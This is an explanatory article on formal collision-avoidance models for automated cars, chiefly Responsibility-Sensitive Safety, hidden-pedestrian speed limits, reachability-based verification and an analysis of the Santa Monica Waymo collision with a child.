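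The proof is by induction over time and assumes that everyone starts at a safe distance and always responds properly. At any later moment, two road users are not touching if at least one of their two distances is safe. If neither is safe, one was still safe just before the danger began, which by definition means that proper responses from then on will keep the two apart. Both do respond properly, so they don't collide before a distance is safe again or they have stopped. The same argument applies to each later dangerous situation, so no collision can ever occur. A car can therefore protect itself against its own mistakes in the distant future by checking only present positions and speeds.

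The car also needs to check only its own distance to each other road user. With twenty of them around, it makes twenty checks instead of searching through every combination of what they might do together. This is enough because the required responses can't conflict. Each one limits how the car may accelerate along its own route or across it. If one neighbour's position requires the car to brake and another's requires it to stop drifting left, it can do both. If two require braking, it brakes at the higher rate. A rule that told the car to move away from anyone too close would fail if the car had neighbours on both sides. In a parking lot, where there are no lanes, the car brakes along the curve it is already steering, so the responses remain compatible there too.

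Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that nobody collides if everyone follows the rules. When other people may break them, they conclude only that a car following the rules will not be responsible for a collision, provided that it perceives its surroundings correctly, the parameter values hold and its brakes deliver the braking the rules require. The car can still be hit or hit someone who breaks the rules.

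Even the assignment of responsibility can fail when one vehicle hides another. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the one in front swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary car. To be sure of stopping, the follower would have to leave enough room to brake for a hidden stationary car. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) with braking of 10 m/s², that takes 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that ordinary highway traffic runs closer together. RSS therefore lets the follower assume the driver in front keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If that assumption is wrong and there is no room to swerve, the follower hits the stationary car, and neither of them is clearly responsible. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision.

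Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also object to the separate checks because a car can help cause a crash between two others. If it brakes repeatedly, the driver behind may do the same until a third driver runs into the second. They argue in their logic that a car has facilitated an accident if it could have refrained from doing so and didn't, and that RSS permits this. The proof is a partial reply, since the third driver must have been following too closely or responding too late. But many human drivers do follow too closely, and a careful driver takes that into account. An automated car that brakes needlessly in front of a line of tailgaters would comply with RSS as long as it never braked harder than *a*<sub>max,brake</sub>.

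The proof also has practical limits. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* explains that each rule pairs a present condition with a response, and that engineers have to prove every pair separately for its own kind of scenario. Nobody had a complete list of scenarios in 2022, and the existing proofs were written by hand rather than checked by computer. Proving that a large driving program obeys the rules is harder still, particularly if it relies on machine learning. The paper therefore puts RSS in a separate safety layer. The complex program drives while a small monitor checks the distances, and when one is about to become unsafe, a simple controller takes over with the proper response. Safety in the covered scenarios then depends on the monitor and the simple controller, whatever the complex program does.

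### From blame time to danger threshold time

In the 2017 version, the proof and the definition of responsibility both used a car's "blame time", the last safe moment before a dangerous situation. A car was responsible for an accident if it broke the proper-response limits at any point after that moment. The 2018 revision mostly replaces this term with "danger threshold time", the first dangerous moment. The mathematics hardly changes, because the first dangerous moment comes immediately after the last safe one.

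The purpose of the definitions changed more. The 2017 version defined responsibility for an accident alongside the distances, so much of it reads like a method for judging crashes afterwards. The revision presents the proper response as an instruction a car can follow while driving, and covers responsibility only in a short passage near the end.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said from the beginning that they were formalizing common sense rather than legal blame. A court can assign each party a share of the responsibility, as in *Jackson v Murray*, whereas RSS determines only whether each party broke its limits. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* nevertheless describes liability as one of the first uses people pursued for the model, and a clear boundary would be valuable to manufacturers.

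The fairness of this boundary depends on its parameters. If a manufacturer assumes that cars brake at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap in the example at 50 km/h shrinks from 23 metres to 19. If a driver in front then brakes at 8 m/s² because a dog has run into the road, an automated car that keeps the shorter gap and can brake at only 4 m/s² hits her from behind. Under RSS she is responsible because she exceeded the assumed limit, which she may never have heard of, but most people would blame the car for following too closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to settle the values, which would at least keep manufacturers from choosing them alone.

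### Uncertain brakes and roads

The formula treats braking as a fixed number, but the braking a car can achieve depends on its tires, the weather and the shape of the road. Koopman and colleagues list many reasons it varies. Brakes work less well when they overheat or are splashed by a puddle. In a bend, tires use some of their grip to turn, which leaves less for stopping. On a snowy road, the car in front may have its wheels on cleared tracks while the one behind is slightly to the side, on ice. The driver in front may also have upgraded the brakes or tires.

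Slopes alone noticeably change the gap required. On a 10% descent, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s². If the rear car in the example can brake at only 4 m/s² on the flat, the descent increases the gap it needs at 50 km/h from 23 metres to 30.

To cover every condition at once, a car would have to assume the worst value for each parameter, and it would then keep a gap that passengers would not accept on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under a range of conditions. The gap is 1.4 metres if the rear car can brake at 1 *g* (the acceleration of gravity) or more and the front car at no more than 0.3 *g*. It is around 40 metres if both cars are on a good road surface, and 727 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip.

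Their remedy is to divide the car's operating conditions into many small sets, which they call micro-operational design domains. One might cover flat, dry highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another might cover icy hills. Each set has its own limits on braking and friction, and engineers can prove that the RSS distance is sufficient for each one. The car uses prior expectations as well as its sensors to estimate which set applies, and switches between sets accordingly. If the temperature is near freezing and a bridge is coming up, it should switch to the set for icy bridges before it detects any ice.

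This is a sensible way to organize the problem, but the proof now guarantees a safe distance only if the car has chosen the right set, which is a matter of probability. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may seem only to move the uncertainty around, but argue that it puts the uncertainty where engineers can deal with it more easily. Developers then need data on how often the car picks the wrong set, so this part of the system still depends on the statistics that RSS was meant to avoid. The criticism comes from a friendly source, since Intel, then Mobileye's owner, funded the work and employed Weast.

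### Caution in traffic and recent changes to the model

A gap of 23 metres at 50 km/h is 1.6 seconds. Driving instructors recommend two seconds, but many drivers keep less than 1.6, and in dense traffic another driver is likely to move into the gap. The automated car then has to brake to restore its distance, which may make room for yet another driver to move in.

RSS is meant to limit this kind of timidity when the automated car changes lanes. The car may move into a gap that requires the driver behind to slow down, as long as she has time to respond and brake moderately. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat this as a sixth rule and formalize it as a permission to drive assertively. The permission imposes on the driver behind, who hasn't agreed to brake and may be looking at a phone. If she takes longer to respond than the assumed time ρ, the gap is too short, and she would be responsible under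 RSS.

A car can safely keep a shorter distance if it has more ways to respond. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* cites work that allows swerving as well as braking, so the car can drive closer to others when there is room beside it.

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses shorter distances than RSS because its purpose is to test cars rather than drive them. It describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and replaces them with the limits of physics, assuming that cars react instantly and brake as hard as they can. For two cars at 50 km/h, where the front one can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear one at 7 m/s², the resulting minimum distance is 1.7 metres. The program controls the traffic around a simulated automated car and looks for situations where the car crashes even though it could physically have avoided the collision. It produced collision rates 6.2 percentage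 points higher than comparable methods, and further training on these situations reduced later crashes. Many of the situations fall between the two limits, 1.7 and 23 metres in this example, where the distance is already dangerous under RSS but a perfect driver could still avoid the collision.

Other work keeps the distances and changes the response time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies cars that send some of their planning to a nearby server, which saves computing power on board but adds delay from the wireless connection. In simulations, the response time was 0.319 seconds with planning on board and 0.450 seconds with planning on the server. Switching back to onboard planning took another 0.054 seconds if the car's own planner was already running in standby.

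They therefore added a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous. The car enters it when the distance is too short for the server's response time but still long enough for the car to switch back and respond by itself. In this state, the car keeps using the server but prepares to take over. With the acceleration and braking values from the example above, a car at 50 km/h would be in the guarded state when it is between about 20 and 22 metres from the car in front.

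In eight test drives on public roads in Ulm, Germany, the situation went from safe to guarded and back to safe seven times, and the car avoided an unnecessary switch. The situation went from guarded to dangerous six times, when the car was already prepared, and directly from safe to dangerous four times, without warning. The test car used longer response times than the simulation, partly to make critical situations easier to create.

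The response times from the simulation are 99th percentiles, so one response in a hundred takes longer. At ten planning cycles a second, Dehler and colleagues expect a longer response about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle begins a tenth of a second later and will probably be on time. That may be good enough in practice, but the proof requires a response time ρ that the car never exceeds.

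## Pedestrians and children hidden from view

Cars follow lanes, so RSS can treat the distances ahead and to the side separately. A pedestrian on a residential street may set off in any direction, and a child behind a parked car may do so before an approaching car can detect her. RSS covers both cases, but its rule for the hidden child changed between 2017 and 2018, which affects who would be responsible for a collision like the one in Santa Monica.

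### Pedestrians in plain view

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set rules for pedestrians who have no obvious route, such as a zebra crossing or a sidewalk beside a fast road. If the pedestrian is standing still, the car must consider every straight line leading away from her. If she is moving, the car assumes that she can change direction only by a limited amount during the response time and then continues in a straight line. Her possible paths form a triangle that widens ahead of her.

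Priority depends on the type of road. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street. On some roads with sidewalks, cars have priority and don't have to allow for someone suddenly running out. At a zebra crossing with traffic lights, priority changes with the lights. RSS treats a pedestrian who steps out against a red light like a driver who runs one, so an approaching car must brake if it has room to stop.

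The model has no separate priority rules or parameters for children. A car with priority may therefore drive as if a five-year-old will stay on the sidewalk, although the principle of trust in German and Austrian law doesn't cover a child that age.

The safe distance from a pedestrian is the distance she might cover before she stops. For a standing pedestrian, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets this at 50 centimetres, which allows 25 centimetres for her to accelerate to 1 m/s and 25 for her to stop.

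This figure holds only if the pedestrian stops, and she will stop only if she has noticed the car. A child who keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² has moved one metre after one second. By then, a car that was travelling at 50 km/h and took half a second to respond is still doing 39 km/h.

### A mistake in the running example

Another example has a pedestrian running along a residential road at 10 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put her safe distance at roughly 15 metres, using the same parameters as for the standing pedestrian. But with *v* = 2.78 m/s, a response time ρ of 0.5 s, and acceleration and braking *a* of 2 m/s², the distance is only about 5 metres:

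$$v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2a} = 1.39 + 0.25 + 3.57 \approx 5.2 \text{ m}$$

She would need 15 metres only if she braked at about 0.5 m/s² and took seven seconds to stop. The mistake remains in the 2018 revision and in Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a 2018 paper that applies the model to common types of crash.

The wrong figure matters because Mobileye uses it to argue that cars can't be ready for every hidden child. In the paper's example, a child runs out from behind a parked car at 10 km/h, and the approaching car's camera detects her only when the car is less than 0.3 metres from her path. She supposedly needs 15 metres to stop, more than the width of most residential roads, so the car must be able to stop before it reaches her path. Mobileye concludes that the car would have to drive slower than 1 m/s, even if it passed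 5 metres from the parked cars, and calls this too defensive.

With the correct figure of 5.2 metres, the argument only just works for a gap of 5 metres and fails for a gap of 6. It also leaves out time. The child needs 1.8 seconds to cover 5 metres, whereas a car 5 metres long travelling at 30 km/h is completely past her line after about 0.6 seconds. RSS's own rules for crossing routes would count this as safe because the car and the child cannot be at the crossing point at the same time. Having to drive at a crawl is a problem mainly where the gap is narrow.

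### The 2017 rule for a hidden child

Drivers who hit a child often say that they couldn't see her, and they are usually told that they should have been more careful. To define how careful, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced the exposure time, the first moment at which nothing blocks the view between the car and the other person or vehicle. For a child, this is when the driver could first have seen her, even if he was looking elsewhere. From then on, the car has to respond to her as it would to anyone else in plain view.

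A car may not be able to stop in time when a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstacle, so the 2017 version has a special rule for this case. A car that hits such a pedestrian is not responsible if it meets two conditions. First, it does not accelerate during its response time, and then brakes until it stops or the collision occurs. Second, its average speed between the exposure time and the collision is lower than the pedestrian's.

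Both averages cover the same period, so the second condition really compares distances. The car must have travelled less far than the child. Suppose she appears *x* metres to the side of the car's path. She has to cover at least *x* metres before the front of the car can hit her, so a car that always stops within *x* metres meets the condition however fast she runs. That is, its stopping distance must satisfy

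$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le x$$

Multiplying by 2*a* gives *v*² + 2*a*ρ*v* − 2*ax* ≤ 0. The positive solution of the corresponding equation is the highest speed allowed:

$$v_{max}(x) = a\left(-\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2 + \frac{2x}{a}}\right)$$

This is the earlier formula for stopping within a clear stretch of road, except that *x* is now the gap to the side. For a gap of 1.5 metres, braking of 6 m/s² and a response time of 0.3 seconds, *v*<sub>max</sub> is 2.8 m/s, or about 10 km/h. The car travels 0.84 metres before it brakes and 0.66 metres while braking, which adds up to 1.5 metres.

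| Gap to the side | Highest speed with ρ = 0.3 s | Highest speed with ρ = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 4 km/h | 3 km/h |
| 1 m | 8 km/h | 6 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 10 km/h | 8 km/h |
| 3 m | 16 km/h | 13 km/h |
| 7 m | 27 km/h | 24 km/h |

A car that keeps to these speeds can still hit a child. In the example with a gap of 1.5 metres, a child running at 10 km/h reaches the car's path 0.54 seconds after she appears, and the car travels 1.34 metres in that time. If she appeared slightly more than 1.34 metres ahead of the car, the front hits her, but at no more than 5 km/h. If she appeared closer, the front has already passed and she may run into the side.

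A car that brakes continuously until it hits a child is moving slower at impact than its average speed while braking. If that average is lower than the child's, the car hits her at less than her own average speed. The rule therefore limits the harm as well as the responsibility, and developers don't have to decide how fast a child might run. But the faster the child runs, the more readily the rule excuses the car, which is uncomfortable because children who chase balls into the road tend to run.

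### Two answers from 2018

Mobileye's 2018 paper keeps both conditions. The revised version of the original RSS paper, also from 2018, drops the comparison of average speeds, along with *v*<sub>max</sub>.

In its place, the revision defines "unreasonable situations", which a car may assume will not occur. One is a hidden road user moving faster than a limit that depends on the place and on who has priority. The car must be ready for anyone moving within that limit. For the child behind the parked car, the revision specifies only that the car may assume she will not "perform a cut-in", a term it otherwise uses for vehicles that move into another's path.

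How fast the car may drive now depends on the maximum speed assumed for hidden pedestrians, which the revision doesn't set. If that maximum is close to zero, the car can pass parked vehicles almost as if nobody were behind them, but if it is the speed of a running child, the car has to drive very slowly through narrow gaps. Mobileye's common-sense rules still include taking extra care where something blocks the view, but the 2017 formula specified how fast the car could drive there.

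### Slowing down enough to stop

Graubohm and colleagues calculated a speed limit for avoiding the collision itself. Their formula has the same form as *v*<sub>max</sub> but uses the distance along the road to the point where a hidden person might step out. They also have to assume how fast that person would move. The limit applies only while the person could reach the car's path before the front of the car has passed, and it ends as soon as the sensors can detect that nobody is there.

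In the main simulation, a pedestrian walks at 1.6 m/s, and the car reacts in one second and brakes at 6.5 m/s². None of these values is a worst case. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, a car passing a single recreational vehicle 1 metre away has to start slowing about 20 metres before it, and for a short stretch it must stay below 1 m/s. With the same braking and reaction time, the 2017 RSS formula gives a similar result, a *v*<sub>max</sub> of 0.93 m/s for a gap of 1 metre.

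In a harder simulation, oncoming traffic forced the car to pass three recreational vehicles at a distance of 32.5 centimetres. The posted limit was 30 km/h, but extreme assumptions cut the car's speed limit to 23 metres an hour.

| | No slowing for hidden people | Main assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest calculated speed limit | None | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed while passing | 8.33 m/s (30 km/h) | 2.86 m/s (10 km/h) | 0.52 m/s (2 km/h) |
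| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

The car takes twelve extra seconds to pass just three parked vehicles, and it brakes hard before each one. It would still hit some people, because a child on a bicycle or roller skates can move much faster than 1.6 m/s, and someone could jump out of one of the parked vehicles.

Wider gaps and better-placed sensors reduce the delay. The simulated car has sensors at its front corners, so it can see past a parked vehicle before most of its body is alongside. If the sensors were only on the roof or behind the windshield, it would have to slow more beside tall vehicles. Next to a parked car with a low hood, a roof sensor might let it rule out a hidden child much earlier. Cities could also remove the parking spaces closest to the traffic.

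### Responsibility and acceptable risk

Graubohm and colleagues object that RSS mainly serves to rule out responsibility, not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also find it contradictory, because Mobileye rejects slowing for every possible child as too defensive, but its condition on average speeds could require driving below 10 km/h beside parked vehicles.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Mobileye rejects speeds low enough to rule out any collision with a running child, while the condition on average speeds allows some collisions and limits how hard they are. For a gap of 5 metres, *v*<sub>max</sub> is 22 km/h with the braking and response time used above, compared with the 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) that Mobileye rejects. In a narrow street, though, the rule is almost as defensive as the behavior it was meant to avoid.

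The best reply to the main objection is that the 2017 rule does limit the risk, because the car can't be moving faster than a running child when it hits her. Calculating the remaining risk would require data on how often people step out from behind parked vehicles. Graubohm and colleagues acknowledge that they would need such data too, so their formula doesn't show that the risk is acceptable either. They want the public, not just developers, to decide which collisions a car need not avoid. RSS allows for this because its parameters are meant to be set by regulators.

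This reply is much weaker for the 2018 revision. Without a value for the speed of hidden pedestrians, nobody can calculate how hard the car might hit one. A regulator could supply the value, but would then be deciding how much risk is acceptable, which RSS leaves open.

### Estimating how likely a hidden pedestrian is

The formulas so far depend on whether a child could be behind a vehicle, which is nearly always possible. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the probability of a collision below a chosen tolerance ε.

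Their program first simulates many crossings from different starting positions and speeds. In each one, pedestrians emerge at random times from behind a parked truck, and the car brakes when it sees them. The share of runs without a collision gives an estimate Ψ of the probability of getting past safely. While driving, the car looks up Ψ for its current position and speed. If Ψ is at least 1 − ε, it drives normally. Otherwise it chooses the acceleration closest to normal that satisfies

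$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge -0.2\,\bigl(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\bigr)$$

When Ψ is too low, the right-hand side is positive, so the car has to act to raise Ψ again. In practice, the car slows down before the truck and speeds up after passing the critical point.

In one test, the car started 120 metres away at 6 m/s with a tolerance of 5%. It got past safely in 98% of 50 runs and took 23.5 seconds on average. A controller that braked whenever there was any hidden risk was equally safe but took 31.4 seconds. A car that held its speed collided in about a quarter of its runs. A planner designed for the worst case collided in 10%, partly because its model of how the car moved was slightly inaccurate. When a method offers a guarantee, that guarantee also depends on the model of the car.

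A tolerance of one collision per 50 parked trucks is suitable only for a demonstration. Checking a tolerance of one in a million would take millions of runs with realistic pedestrians. In the demonstration, every pedestrian walked at exactly 1 m/s and the program was given the rate at which they appeared, but on most streets nobody knows how often children run out.

Still, the approach can use information that the distance formulas leave out. A van parked on an industrial estate at night and one parked outside a school at 8:30 in the morning may hide the same amount of road, but a child is much more likely to be behind the second. A car that estimates this probability can pass the van outside the school more slowly.

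### The collision in Santa Monica

The Waymo taxi that hit the nine-year-old in Santa Monica had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street with nobody on board. It was about 8:30 a.m., the weather was clear and the road was dry. The queue of five vehicles was in the opposite lane, to the taxi's left.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the girl got out on the side away from the taxi, then crossed behind the Suburban. The taxi, travelling at 17 mph, struck her near its front-right headlight. She came from the taxi's left, so she must have already crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the curb, and later reported minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called emergency services, and the taxi waited nearby for the police.

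NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the federal regulator's investigation, instead describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV, with several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. Police said she crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*. Whether the SUV was queuing or double-parked makes little difference to the choice of speed, because either way the taxi was passing tall vehicles next to a school while parents were dropping off their children.

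The taxi was below the 25-mph limit where the collision occurred. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the taxi had probably been speeding moments earlier, since a 15-mph zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before that point. The taxi could also have left the zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17 before the girl appeared. NHTSA is examining how the system is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether it obeys speed limits. An estimated 3,067 vehicles were using the same system. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not published a probable cause.

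The NTSB's account doesn't give the gap between the queue and the taxi, so applying the 2017 RSS formula to the collision is only an illustration. At 17 mph, assuming a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the formula would have required a gap of about 7 metres, the width of two traffic lanes. Vehicles in neighbouring lanes usually pass much closer. With a gap of 1.5 metres, the formula would have limited the taxi to 6 mph.

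The rule's condition on average speeds can be checked without knowing the gap. Waymo says the taxi was moving at just under 6 mph when it hit the girl. If it braked steadily, it averaged at least 11.5 mph (18.5 km/h) from the moment she became visible, and more if it took time to respond. Unless she was running faster than that, the taxi would be responsible under the 2017 rule. It would probably not be responsible under the 2018 revision, because it could assume that nobody would run out between the cars.

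### Reacting quickly and slowing beforehand

Waymo's comparison, in which an attentive human hits the girl at about 14 mph, appears to use the company's published driver model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). The model represents someone who is sober and watching the danger, which many real drivers are not. The modeled driver starts to respond when the scene stops matching what he expected, and takes longer if the evidence builds up gradually. He then brakes or steers as people typically do in an emergency.

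The human driver would have to start braking roughly 0.35 seconds later than the taxi to hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6. This estimate assumes that the taxi responded in half a second, that both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², and that both reach the girl at the same point on the road. Braking earlier is a real advantage because a pedestrian's risk of serious injury rises steeply with impact speed.

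However, the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph. On the same assumptions, the girl became visible when the taxi was about 8 metres from the point of impact. The table gives the outcome for lower approach speeds if she had appeared at the same distance.

| Approach speed | Taxi (ρ = 0.5 s) | Attentive human (ρ = 0.85 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.9 m short | Hits her at 9 mph |
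| 13 mph | Stops 2.3 m short | Stops 0.3 m short |

The taxi would have just avoided her if it had been travelling at about 16 mph. Small reductions in speed matter this much because a car that has slowed to 6 mph needs only another 60 centimetres to stop. Even with a faster response time of 0.3 seconds and harder braking of 8 m/s², the highest speeds at which they would have avoided her are still about 16 mph for the taxi and 13 mph for the human driver.

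So an attentive driver who reacted more slowly than the taxi, but passed the queue at 13 mph, would not have hit the girl. Waymo's comparison can't show whether a careful driver would have chosen that speed, and many drivers would have gone faster. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who heads a University of San Francisco initiative on autonomous vehicles, points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. Riggs adds that a faster collision would have been much more severe.

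Simulations by Graubohm and colleagues show that it would be unreasonable to require a car to slow for every parked vehicle in a city. The case for slowing is much stronger outside a school at drop-off time, because hidden children are likely and the delay is short. If the queue was about 35 metres long, passing it at 13 mph instead of 17 would have taken an extra second and a half.

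## Planning for every position a person could reach

The calculations for Santa Monica assumed that the girl crossed the road along a single path. A pedestrian in plain view can also turn round, stop halfway or run diagonally, so a car that plans around one path will sometimes pick the wrong one. The car can instead compute the pedestrian's reachable set, which is every place they could be at a given time under stated limits on speed and acceleration, and stay out of it entirely.

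### How fast the set grows

Suppose the only limit is a top speed of 2 m/s. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, uses this value by default because it is about where walking turns into running. After *t* seconds, the pedestrian must be somewhere in a disk with a radius of 2*t* metres and an area of

$$\pi(2t)^2 = 4\pi t^2$$

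| Time | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 m | 13 m² |
| 2 s | 4 m | 50 m² |
| 3 s | 6 m | 113 m² |
| 5 s | 10 m | 314 m² |

Doubling the time quadruples the area a person could reach. After five seconds, this disk is bigger than a tennis court, and a car that had to avoid all of it could hardly use the street.

A limit on acceleration shrinks the set of positions a person could reach, since nobody reaches 2 m/s instantly. Koschi caps acceleration at 0.6 m/s², so a person standing still can get at most 2.7 metres away in three seconds, and the area falls from 113 to 23 m². If she is already walking, the set shifts ahead of her because she needs time to stop or turn.

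Traffic rules further shrink the area a pedestrian could reach. Koschi's program removes the parts of the road that she may not lawfully enter, and puts them back when her movements show that she is entering anyway. This works much like the principle of trust. If she approaches the curb too fast to stop, the program adds the area in which she could still come to a halt. If she keeps going, it adds a corridor 2 metres wide straight across the road. Koschi also suggests lifting this restriction in advance for a child playing beside the road.

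### A proof that lasts until the car has stopped

A car's planner usually looks several seconds ahead, and by then the reachable sets may cover the road. The car can still drive because it only has to prove that the next fraction of a second of its plan is safe and that it can safely stop after that. Once it has stopped in a suitable place, it can't run into anyone, however large the sets become.

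Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already tested the idea of checking plans against such sets on a real car. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, turned it into a method for arbitrary urban traffic. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The car's ordinary planner proposes an intended plan for the next several seconds.
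2. A separate program computes where every other road user could lawfully be during each short interval.
3. The program takes the first piece of the intended plan and attaches a fail-safe plan, which brings the car from the end of that piece to a standstill in a safe area.
4. It checks that neither part touches any of the reachable sets.
5. If the check succeeds in time, the car drives the first piece. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed, including the fail-safe ending.

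The proof is again by induction. The car starts parked, which is safe. From then on, it always follows a plan that has passed the check, and an old plan stays valid because its sets already included everything others could lawfully do. If the computer fails to find a new plan, the car makes the stop already included in the old one.

In tests of the method, the first piece lasted 0.6 seconds and the computation took 0.18 seconds on average. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs another 2.3 seconds to stop, so its proof has to cover about three seconds. At 30 km/h, the proof has to cover about two seconds, and the pedestrian's disk has about half the area. Slowing down helps because the car needs less road to stop and the person has less time to enter that stretch of road.

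Pek and colleagues guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car will not collide with anyone who obeys traffic law. RSS provides a similar guarantee but prescribes particular responses, whereas their method allows any maneuver that avoids the sets of reachable positions.

### Tests on recordings and on a real car

Pek and colleagues recorded traffic from a BMW 7 Series and ran their method on the recordings. In one scenario, the car wants to turn left across a cycle lane and oncoming traffic. For about three seconds, the program can't rule out that the car would get stuck behind a cyclist in the intersection as an oncoming vehicle arrives, so the fail-safe plan stops the car before the intersection. Once the cyclist has gone by, a new plan passes the check and the car turns.

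In another scenario, a man walks along the sidewalk looking at his phone and then crosses in front of the car. Three new plans in a row fail the check, so the car slows down using the fail-safe plan it already had. This worked only because the researchers had relaxed the rule against crossing for this man, since he seemed inattentive. The method doesn't determine whether a car should trust him or the woman looking at her phone at the curb.

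The researchers also swapped in a planner that ignored all other road users. The car still avoided everyone, though it braked at up to 6 m/s² before the left turn. In the scenario with the man on his phone, it averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s it averaged with the normal planner. This is good evidence that the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner. But the people in a recording can't react to the car, so the tests don't show what a real pedestrian would do if a car braked late in front of him.

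Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (2021), tested the method on a real car in 127 driving experiments. Their version starts the fail-safe plan at the last moment it would still work, to interfere as little as possible. In one experiment, they placed a foam pedestrian beside the lane and had the software treat it as walking into the road at 1.5 m/s. The car, travelling at 44 km/h, swerved into the next lane and stopped there.

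They also measured how often the method would interfere with ordinary driving. A human drove a 17-kilometre route into Munich, and the program later checked the driver's choices as if they were intended plans. In the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed. Of the 101 that failed, 47 were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. The other 54 were needless, 33 of them because the program lacked some right-of-way rules. In a drive of average length, 23 minutes, needless interventions at that rate would have lasted about 12 seconds in total.

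That is a small drawback, although the route included country roads and the driver usually had the right of way. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) also reports user studies in which passengers felt safer and more comfortable when adaptive cruise control included the fail-safe layer.

### Where stopping is dangerous

A vehicle is passively safe if it is always at rest before any contact occurs. This standard suits a delivery robot on a sidewalk, because people can easily walk around it when it stops. The standard also doesn't require people to avoid the robot, which still meets it if someone walks into the robot while it is stationary.

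Passive safety is too weak for roads because, as Koschi points out, it doesn't require a vehicle to stop in a way that lets others avoid it. Suppose an automated car stops 40 metres beyond a blind bend. A truck driver who comes round the bend at 80 km/h, responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 83 metres to stop, so the truck hits the car. The car still counts as passively safe because it was stationary when it was hit.

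Pek and colleagues therefore restrict where a fail-safe plan may end. The map marks areas where the car must not stop, such as intersections, and the program accepts only plans that end elsewhere. So in the left-turn scenario, the car must either wait before the intersection or be certain of getting through. The restriction makes the fallback safer but harder to find, because a car in the middle of a turn may have to keep going even when braking would be the simplest way to avoid a pedestrian.

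### The encounter as a game

A fail-safe plan is fixed in advance, so it has to avoid every place the person could reach. A car that can respond as the person moves has more options. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability accounts for this by modeling the encounter as a game in which the car tries to avoid a collision and the person is assumed to try to cause one. The situation is unsafe if the car can't prevent a collision even by playing perfectly.

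Treating a pedestrian as a hostile opponent covers every possible behavior, because a car that can escape someone who is trying to collide with it can also escape someone who is careless. The method does not require believing that pedestrians want to be hit.

The computation works backwards. It starts with the situations in which the two are already touching, then finds those from which the opponent can force contact a moment later, and so on. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, give the equation as

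$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Bigl\{0,\ \max_{u_A}\min_{u_B}\ \nabla V \cdot f(z,u_A,u_B)\Bigr\} = 0, \qquad V(z,0)=\ell(z)$$

Here *z* describes the positions and movements of both players, and ℓ(*z*) is the gap between them, which is negative if they overlap. The function *f* gives the change in *z* when the car chooses the control *u<sub>A</sub>* and the opponent *u<sub>B</sub>*. Time runs backwards from zero, and *V*(*z*, *t*) is the smallest gap that occurs within |*t*| seconds if both play as well as they can.

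The "max" represents the car's attempt to widen the gap, and the "min" beside it represents the opponent's reply that is worst for the car. The outer minimum with zero is needed because *V* records the closest approach, which cannot increase when the game lasts longer. A situation is unsafe if *V* is negative.

The limits on *u<sub>A</sub>* and *u<sub>B</sub>* determine how much each agent must do to avoid a collision. In an example from Leung and colleagues, one car merges onto a highway in front of another already in the lane. They reduce how sharply the second car may steer and accelerate in the game, because its driver should not bear equal responsibility. They let the merging car keep its full steering and braking but limit its top speed. These changes substantially alter the set of unsafe situations, which now reflects the merging car's duty to leave enough room.

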